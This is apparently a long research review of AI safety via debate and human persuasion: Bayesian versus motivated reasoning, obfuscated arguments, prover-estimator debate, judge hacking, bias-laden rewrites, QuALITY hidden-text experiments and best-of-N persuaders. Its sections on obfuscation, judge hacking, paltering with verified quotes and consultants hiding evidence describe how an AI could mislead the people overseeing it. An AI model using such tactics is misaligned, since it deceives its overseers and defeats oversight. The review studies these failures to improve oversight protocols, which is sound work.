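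These accounts lead to different predictions about unwelcome truths. Suppose members of one group give an unwelcome but true claim a 20% chance, while everyone else gives it 60%. Both hear a good argument with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are Bayesians who trust the speaker equally, the group's estimate should rise to 50% and everyone else's to 86%. Coppock would expect roughly the same result, with both estimates rising by a similar number of points. If the group's members are protecting their identity, they might look harder for flaws and treat the argument as almost worthless. If they gave it a likelihood ratio of 1.2, their estimate would rise only to 23%.

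Motivated reasoning could therefore reverse the truth advantage. If people examine an unwelcome truth closely but accept a welcome falsehood with little scrutiny, even a poor argument for the falsehood might persuade them more than a good argument for the truth. On the other two accounts, the better argument should still have more effect, even in a group that dislikes its conclusion. Hearing more good arguments should bring that group closer to the truth, unless its members come to distrust everyone who makes them.

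If an experimenter records only the judges' final answers, these accounts can be hard to tell apart, because a low starting belief can look like a refusal to listen. In the example, the Bayesian members of the offended group moved 30 points and everyone else moved 26. But the members ended at 50%, so many of them might still choose the false answer, while nearly everyone else would choose the true one. A better test would compare people from different groups who start with the same belief about the claim. The Bayesian account predicts that they will respond the same way if they also trust the speaker equally, while Kahan's account predicts that group loyalty will still make a difference.

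Tappin, Rand and colleagues came closer to isolating loyalty in a 2023 experiment on 24 policy issues. Some Americans read an argument for a policy, and some also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions influenced people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments had about as much effect on people who knew their leader disagreed as on those who didn't. Group loyalty seems to have influenced their opinions separately, without making them less receptive to the arguments. However, the participants answered a survey in private, so they faced no social consequences for agreeing with the other side. Kahan's theory predicts more resistance when friends or colleagues are likely to find out.

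In the COVID-19 experiment, people with opposing views also responded similarly. When judges began with the wrong answer and a single persuader argued for the right one, 77.5% of mainstream judges (40 sessions) and 72.1% of sceptics (43 sessions) changed their minds. This looks like Coppock's parallel movement, but the samples were small and the claims may not have threatened either group very much. The two groups had been almost equally accurate before any discussion, which would be surprising if most of the true claims had offended one of them. A strong supporter of masks, for example, could easily accept the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

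Jones and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not extend to politics or ethics, where people's views are often part of who they are. On these topics, a judge can be very confident but know little that would help her test an argument, since her confidence may come mostly from hearing her friends agree. If confident judges resist false arguments because they have knowledge to check them against, this kind of confidence should protect them little.

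## Whether a lie is easier to refute than to defend

A judge who cannot test a claim may still reach the right answer if an opponent of the claim can test it for her. This is why Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models through debate. In this zero-sum game, two debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information.

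The proposal in "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) depends on its central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, Irving and his coauthors hope that each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that training will lead debaters to that strategy.

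### Narrowing a dispute to one step

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater gives the strongest reply instead of listing everything there is to say about either place, so the judge has to consider only one line of argument. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii, because a debater who changes her answer loses.

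The same method works for disputes too long for the judge to check. Suppose Alice presents a club's 1,024-line accounts and claims that the final balance is £8,000, when it is really £7,000 because one line is wrong. Bob asks her for the balance after line 512. If she gives the true figure, the error must be in the second half, and if she gives a false one, there must be an error in the first half. Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice has to give the balance in the middle of that half.

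Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds they disagree about a single line. Alice now claims that the club had £3,200, paid out £500 and was left with £3,700. The judge can see that this is wrong without checking the other 1,023 lines. For a million lines, Bob would need only about 20 rounds.

If Alice's total is right, she can give the true figure every time, and they will end at a correct line whichever half Bob disputes. If it is false, she has to lie about a half, then a quarter, and finally a single line. The advantage of telling the truth here comes from the opponent and the rules, and the judge only needs to be able to check one subtraction.

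Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple algorithm that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. With a proof from one side, it can settle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With a perfectly played debate, it can settle those in PSPACE, which includes working out who would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limit on turns. The researchers call these results only analogies. The debaters in the proof have unlimited computing power, and the judge applies its rule without error.

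Under the original proposal, judges also had to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than to defend, the best debaters would never lie under this rule. Michael and colleagues dropped it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Under a strict version, a debater with the right answer could lose for making a false statement about something that didn't matter.

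### When neither side can find the false step

Bob could find the error in the accounts because he could add up the numbers himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates where claims couldn't be checked so easily. They had people debate physics questions and changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement and let the opponent question the copy. Since the copy would have no information about which part of the argument was later disputed, it could not tailor its answers to the dispute.

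They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows which of the many steps is wrong.

For example, computers can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but no known method can quickly find the factors of every such number. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. Some widely used codes are secure only because nobody can do this in a reasonable time.

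Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is wrong. If Bob halves the dispute as before but has to guess which half contains the error, his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, the same as if he picked a single step at random. Even if he could check 100 different steps, he would find the error only about 10% of the time, and he would need 973 checks to reach 95%. Checks that find no error also give the judge little evidence that the argument is sound. If she initially thought it had a 50% chance of being flawed, seeing 100 correct steps should lower her estimate only to about 47%.

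The judge's mistakes make this harder. If she wrongly rejects one true step in a hundred, a randomly chosen step will fail 1.0% of the time in a sound argument and 1.1% of the time in the flawed one, even if she never accepts a false step. Heavier penalties for a failed step would therefore fall on honest and dishonest debaters almost equally. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about the final steps to favour the right answer, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

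Bob could ask the judge to reject the whole argument because it must contain an error somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of similar length.

Obfuscated arguments are also easy to make. The debater starts with the answer she has to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that this claim supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support her answer. She never has to know which of her claims are false, so questioning a saved copy of her would not reveal them. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

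They don't think the prime number example would defeat a debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. An honest expert often knows the answer from experience and has to construct a long argument for a listener without it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI models, whose computations may be short in the form the models use but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

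Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably have exposed a false one. The argument must therefore be either short or robust. In a robust argument, many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. If at least 200 of the 1,024 steps had to be wrong, for instance, ten random checks of a false argument would find an error about 89% of the time.

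### Making the arguer bet on single steps

One way to avoid obfuscation is to debate without narrowing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes debate rules that let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so the rules don't help when the argument would be too long in that form.

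In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debate still narrows to smaller claims, but Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was, and she loses points if she gets the direction wrong.

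Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, all of them necessary, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess, and Alice would survive nine times in ten. Under the new rules, Bob says that one of the parts is false, so the conclusion fails, and he gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low. If the part is true, as it is nine times in ten, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

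0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice would also average zero by saying that 90% is too high. If all ten parts were true and Bob gave the same estimates, she would gain 0.1 every time. An honest prover can therefore gain from Bob's unjustified doubts, while a prover who has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself cannot. The full protocol also rewards Alice for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in successive rounds, and for agreeing with his first estimate of the answer.

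With 1,000 necessary parts, Bob could reject a true conclusion by giving each part a 0.1% chance of being false, and an honest Alice would gain only 0.001 for exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot greatly affect the conclusion. In their example, two thirds of studies find a drug effective, so a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. In an argument with 100 necessary steps, the same 1% doubt about each step is compatible with certain failure, because one step, equally likely to be any of the 100, might always be wrong.

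The proof also assumes that the honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. A revision dated July 2026 corrected the proof's definition of stability.

The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this error as the safer one, since a false claim should still not win on average. Truth has no advantage on questions without stable arguments, because the protocol rejects true and false claims alike.

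### When the judge gets the last step wrong

All of these protocols assume that the judge rules correctly on the final step. Occasional random mistakes do little damage. If the judge misreads 1% of lines at random, a debate about the club's accounts will end in the wrong ruling about 1% of the time.

But suppose the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, and she always misses it when someone converts a foreign currency the wrong way round. Even if only 1% of the lines involve foreign currency, Alice can put her false figure in one of them. Bob finds it and narrows the dispute to that line, but the judge wrongly accepts it, so Alice wins even though the judge is right about 99% of lines.

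Carro and colleagues, in their 2026 study of judges' beliefs, call exploiting a judge's systematic errors "judge hacking". They report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed how such errors could let dishonest debaters win. On this argument, a judge's average accuracy matters less than her accuracy on the claims she judges worst, if a debater can steer her towards them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had warned that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge, and that a losing debater might complicate the debate to make the result more random.

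Narrowing a debate can backfire, as in the canoe puzzle. An opponent could reduce the whole dispute to whether a rock in a floating canoe displaces its weight in water or only its volume. If the judge has the wrong intuition about this, the outcome depends on the question she is most likely to get wrong. AI judges can fail at the same point. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic problems that their strongest AI judge had decided wrongly. Eleven of the failures came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw.

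People's verdicts also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression that later arguments kept returning to. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The effect of each technique on its own could have been due to chance.

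The experiment didn't test whether an opponent could counter such techniques, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged and nobody in the debate pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that pointing out the manipulation might help. The researchers also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation may work less well.

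### Whether a jury would help

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury with varied members might make judge hacking harder. Suppose each of three jurors misjudges 10 claims out of 100. If they all misjudge the same ten, a majority vote is wrong about those ten, and adding more jurors like them changes nothing. If no two jurors misjudge the same claim, the majority is never wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about roughly three claims. That would be a big improvement if claims came up at random, but a debater who can steer towards any of the 100 can still mislead the jury by choosing one of those three. To prevent this, the jury has to be varied enough that the majority is right about every claim the debater can choose.

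Carro and colleagues tested some simple juries. When people voted after reading a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Individual judges in the pooled debate and discussion data were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added little.

Among AI judges, increasing a panel from three copies of the same model to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels drawn from five models, but accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven copies. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic profiles, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. In all of these tests, the debaters argued for fixed statements rather than searching for claims that would fool the jury, so the results are weak evidence of how well a jury would resist judge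 hacking.

### Why nonsense is often cheaper to produce

People who correct falsehoods for a living tend to say that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it, an observation often called Brandolini's law. This is compatible with lies being easier to refute than to defend, because the refuter's work depends on how many claims she has to answer. Suppose a speaker makes 20 false claims in a minute, and each takes five minutes to refute. Answering them all would take 100 minutes, but if the rules let the refuter pick one claim and settle the whole dispute on it, she needs only five.

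Judging a 20-claim argument by one claim is fair if the conclusion depends on all 20, as a final balance depends on every line of the accounts. If they are 20 separate reasons for the same conclusion, refuting one doesn't refute the other 19. Debate deals with this by making the speaker choose her best reason and win or lose on it. In an interview or on social media, she can drop a refuted claim and move on to the next, and her audience may remember the claims nobody had time to answer.

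An obfuscated argument makes nonsense easy to argue, even under the rules of debate. The refuter needs to find only one error, but finding it may take more work than building the argument did. Lying is harder than refuting when the liar has to commit to details, her opponent can tell which detail is false, and the judge can recognise the error when she sees it.

In the canoe puzzle, an opponent who knows some physics can find the false step at once, but getting the judge to recognise it is harder. If the judge doesn't trust either side's account of how things float, the opponent could suggest that she float a plastic cup with a stone inside it in a bowl of water, then mark the water level before and after moving the stone from the cup into the water.

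## Debate experiments with hidden texts and with equal information

Researchers who test debate usually give the judge evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either side. They let the persuaders read a long text that the judge can't see, and a computer program confirms that the passages they quote come from it. In other experiments, the judge saw everything the persuaders saw, and debate helped less reliably.

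### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

Most of the hidden-text experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers generally choose its science-fiction stories, which are about 28,000 characters long, or roughly 5,000 words. They keep questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but most readers with only 45 seconds got wrong. They then reduce the four answers to two, the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting.

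Asking questions about fiction removes much of the problem of prior knowledge. A judge may already know a fact about physics, but hardly any judge will know why a character in an obscure 1950s story left his planet. In the experiments reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

Khan and colleagues also tried other kinds of exam question, but AI models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The models conceded less often with QuALITY, because its long stories usually contain lines that seem to support the wrong answer.

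The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested one-turn debates in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) and two-turn debates in a similar follow-up paper. People wrote the arguments and other people judged them. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. One or two turns may be too few, since a debater with a single speech has to write it before finding out what the other side will leave out.

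### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023, with longer debates and more experienced debaters. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the website highlighted quotations so that judges knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, which would slightly lower her score. Consultants, who had no opponent, could write and quote twice as much per round to compensate.

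Human judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. If the two set-ups were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. By the end, debaters had shown the judge 3.5% of the story, and consultants 5.8%. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent could have refuted it but didn't, whereas a consultant has to support everything with quotations.

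Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so if consultants argued for the right and wrong answers equally often, judges accepted the right answer in about 88% of the cases where consultants argued for it. On that assumption, consultants with no opponent persuaded judges about 48 percentage points more often when they argued for the right answer than when they argued for the wrong one.

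When GPT-4 replaced the human persuaders, debate no longer helped. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges rejected them 87% of the time. They accepted its right answers only 74% of the time, perhaps because they could never be sure it wasn't lying. These rates imply a truth advantage of about 61 points, larger than the one for human consultants. Because judges caught most of GPT-4's wrong answers without a debate, an opponent had little left to expose. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

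The researchers also read the human debates and consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of these debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to present important evidence. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to leave out important evidence less often, and better consultants to succeed in hiding it more often. These percentages are rough because each set-up produced only about 25 wrong decisions. The comparison between debate and consultancy was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers had collected debates for several months before adding consultancy.

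### AI debaters

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI debaters. They mainly used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old. Debaters wrote about 100 words in each of three rounds, and consultants wrote about twice as much. The table shows accuracy separately for human judges and for an AI judge, which was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judge |
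|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

The human accuracy figures come from different sets of questions. The researchers tested debate and consultancy on 47 questions with 21 judges, but measured unaided accuracy on a separate set of 24. The 89% comes from earlier readers, who answered a less strictly chosen set. Debate's lead over consultancy is more secure, since it held both when human judges only read a finished transcript and when they could question the AI models. Asking questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates.

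Human and AI judges were both more accurate when the persuader had an opponent, but a single persuader helped people far more than it helped the AI judge. In consultancy, the AI judge's 54% accuracy implies a truth advantage of only 8 points, compared with 56 for human judges. The AI judge apparently tended to accept whatever the consultant said. In debate, the human judges' 88% accuracy corresponds to an Elo gap of about 346 points, compared with about 200 for the AI judge.

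Human judges also had a fairly good idea of when they were right. Counting only the decisions they made with at least 75% confidence after reading a debate kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The AI judge was consistently overconfident.

Combining the votes of up to six people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%, a much larger gain than Carro and colleagues found with their human juries. One likely reason is that each judge in the earlier study read a different debate about the same question. If the debater with the right answer argued badly in one debate, it could still argue well in the others, which isn't possible when the whole jury hears a single debate.

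The human judges' mistakes resembled those in the 2023 experiments. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the matter. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge couldn't get the evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. If a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it.

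### How the quotation check works

Debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments put special marks around their quotations. A program then checked whether each marked quotation appeared word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled matches as verified, which human judges saw in green, and the rest as unverified, which they saw in yellow. The program didn't check quotations without the marks.

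The AI judge at first ignored the labels, and its accuracy barely changed when the researchers marked one side's verified quotations as unverified. They then rewrote its instructions to stress that it should trust only verified quotations. After that, its accuracy fell when the true side lost its verified labels and rose when the false side did. AI judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations.

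The program checks that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. In one story, the narrator suspects a man called Gorb of posing as an alien to get a job. "I wasn't buying it," the narrator says, "even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." A debater who wanted to show that the narrator admired Gorb could quote only the last six words, and the program would verify them. Verified quotations therefore prevent a persuader from inventing evidence, but still allow a lot of paltering.

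### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues tested whether any advantage truth has grows or shrinks as persuaders become more skilled. They made their AI models more persuasive with best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one a scorer rates highest.

With N set to 16, a debater writes 16 versions of its next speech. A scoring model that can't see the story reads each version alongside a stock reply in which the opponent says only that its own answer is best. It then estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer, and the debater uses the version with the highest estimate. This method selects for the judge's approval regardless of which answer is right.

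The researchers then held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four AI models with different amounts of optimisation, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters earned higher Elo ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. On a separate set of 400 questions, each debater argued against a copy of itself, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The pattern was similar when two other AI models judged.

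The researchers ran only a small comparison with human judges. People were less accurate when they read debates between weaker models (GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1) than when they read debates between GPT-4 models. But their accuracy was about the same for the two weaker models, even though AI judges had rated those models 139 points apart. A debater's rating with AI judges is evidently only a rough guide to its effect on people.

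In consultancy, by contrast, the AI judge's accuracy fell as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones.

Judges' accuracy was bound to fall eventually as the consultant won more often. If a consultant argues the true and false sides equally often and wins 80% of its cases, it must win at least 60% of the false ones, even if it wins every true one. The judge is then right at most 70% of the time. If the consultant always wins, the judge is right half the time. Debate has no such limit, because each win for one debater is a loss for the other, and both can improve without changing the total number of wins.

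This limit can't explain why optimisation helped incorrect consultants more, unless the correct ones were already close to 100%. Khan and colleagues think RLHF had left the models worse at arguing for wrong answers, so optimisation had more room to improve those arguments. If so, the result reflects how developers had trained these models, and it might not appear with a model that was already good at arguing for wrong answers.

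The same method may have helped the true side in debate because the opponent improved too. Another possible reason is that persuasive debaters used the story better. They quoted more of it, in longer passages, and invented fewer quotations. If the story holds more good evidence for the right answer, a debater who is better at finding evidence will gain more when defending that answer. A consultant can find the same evidence, but one defending the wrong answer can leave it out.

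The result may not extend far beyond these conditions. In the main experiments, the scoring model was the same model as the judge. With a different scoring model, the link between a debater's skill and the judge's accuracy was weaker. Kenton and colleagues, who used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, found that best-of-N had little effect. Stronger debaters made their judges more accurate, but by less than in the earlier study.

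### When the judge can see everything

A judge who can't see the story has to rely on the persuaders, so almost any honest help should improve her accuracy. A judge who can already see the whole question is harder to help. Before turning to hidden texts, Khan and colleagues tested this second case by having GPT-4 debate both sides of exam questions and then judge the debates itself. On nine of ten sets of questions, this was less accurate than the best way of having a single model answer directly. Debate also didn't improve the judge's accuracy when the weaker Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4.

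In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debates with hidden texts and debates with equal information on a larger scale, using only AI judges. They set nine tasks, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were four models of varying strength.

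Debate beat consultancy in every task, but the researchers acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because they had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a more demanding test. When an article was hidden from them, AI judges did better with a debate than alone, though not as well as when they could read the article. When no article was hidden, debate gave a small advantage or none, even when the debaters were stronger than the judge.

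Kenton and colleagues think AI judges may be at a disadvantage here because developers train and test AI models mostly on answering questions directly. A model may therefore be better at solving a problem itself than at weighing two other models' arguments about it.

They also tried open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other has to oppose it. AI judges agreed with the first debater less often than with a consultant who had chosen its own answer. The judges were slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right, but much better at rejecting it when it was wrong. An opponent can therefore limit the damage from a persuader's honest mistakes, even on tasks where debate barely improves overall accuracy.

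Human judges may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, where nobody had a hidden text, people's accuracy rose by about 16 points after they read a debate. AI judges had mixed results on the same subjects. When the researchers didn't assign them any beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

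The human judges in that study were not really on equal terms with the debaters, though, because they were laypeople and the debating model knew far more about the subjects. The AI judges had been right about 85% of the time before any debate, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. The effect of a debate on a judge probably depends on how much the debaters can tell her that she doesn't already know, whether or not an experimenter has hidden it.

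*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when an opponent helps a judge that can see everything. The experiments used only AI models, on programming problems and on visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison for debate than in the earlier experiments.

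The researchers scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For correct solutions, the F1 score combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. It penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 41%.

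The researchers tested five pairs of models. They also reviewed a large sample of the judges' explanations to see how often a judge had checked the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict. The last two columns of the table give these rates.

| Persuader and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
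| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no reliable difference to the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but was still statistically significant.

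In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge working from the solution alone, so it had little to add. The judges in these two pairs also checked solutions less often once they had a critic. They tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence, though they could have tested it.

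Where debate helped, judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. A critic might name an input that would make a program fail, or point out that a proposed rule didn't fit one of the examples, and the judge could then check this itself. The gain came almost entirely from the critic's first message. Further rounds changed few verdicts and didn't improve the scores.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic judges solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. With only five pairs, the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

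The successful judges also scored within about three points of the critic, so they had in effect adopted its verdicts. This is good when the critic is trying to be accurate, as it was here. But it gives little evidence about whether the judges could resist an equally skilled critic trying to make them reject a correct solution.

### How much the quotations contribute

The hidden-text experiments show a much clearer advantage for truth than the equal-information ones, at least with AI judges. But the hidden-text experiments also give judges verified quotations, which most arguments outside the laboratory don't have. The quotations may explain most of that advantage.

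Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not detect it.

Quotations also help the true side because it has more supporting passages to quote. Suppose a story contains twelve passages that support the right answer and four that seem to support the wrong one. If each debater can quote three, the judge sees three on each side and may think the evidence is balanced. If the limit is nine, the true side can quote nine supporting passages and the false side only four.

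Longer debates didn't favour the truth in the experiments, although this example suggests they should. The strongest AI judge did about as well after one or two rounds as after six, and a weaker one became less accurate as the debate went on. Khan and colleagues suspect that the debaters with the right answer weren't finding the best quotations in the story to support it.

The researchers directly tested how much quotations contributed, though only with an AI judge. They ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only its own arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because persuaders defending wrong answers could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so adding the persuaders' arguments helped the false side on balance.

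In Alexander's terms, the quotations were an asymmetric weapon, and the prose was at best a symmetric one. I would not extend this to human judges without a separate test, because they need some explanation of why a line from a story they haven't read matters, and they were much better than the AI judge at recognizing when a lone persuader was misleading them. However, when Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their human judges, 81% said they decided mostly on the basis of quotations.

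In the 2023 experiments, human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. Quotations therefore can't explain the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy, which most likely came from having an opponent who could quote what the other side had left out.

So it makes little sense to ask how much of the advantage comes from the quotations and how much from truth. The program helps whichever side the story supports, which here is the true side. A story can't really support a false answer, since whatever it establishes is true by definition. Other texts can be wrong. If a debater accurately quoted a newspaper's mistake, the judge would see a verified quotation for a false claim. Strictly speaking, these experiments measure the advantage of the side that a trusted text supports.

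The programming problems had no hidden text, but an input that makes a program fail serves much the same purpose as a quotation. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic, because she can work through the program with that input and see whether it fails. She needs to be able to follow the code to do this, whereas anybody can read the green label on a quotation.

If the two sides in the canoe puzzle could quote from a physics textbook the judge trusted, the persuader arguing for "up" could accurately quote that an object under water displaces its own volume. The program would verify the quotation, which would seem to explain why the level rises. But the judge would also need the passage saying that a floating object displaces its own weight in water, and she would see it only if the opponent found and quoted it.

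## What courts and models of courtroom argument show

In court, as in a debate where both sides quote from a trusted textbook, each side can choose which evidence to show but cannot easily invent it. A lawyer may leave a damaging letter out of her case, but she risks prison if she forges a helpful one. Economists' models predict that, under the right conditions, judges will usually reach the truth when rivals can hide evidence but not fake it.

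### Evidence that parties can hide but not forge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when interested parties will reveal everything relevant. Suppose a man selling a used car has an inspection report that scores it from 1 to 10. He can show the report or withhold it, but not alter it. If the score is 10, he will show it. The buyer can therefore infer that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 will also show his report to keep her from grouping his car with worse ones. The same reasoning then applies to an 8, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen without an opposing party, but the buyer has to know that a report exists and treat silence as bad news.

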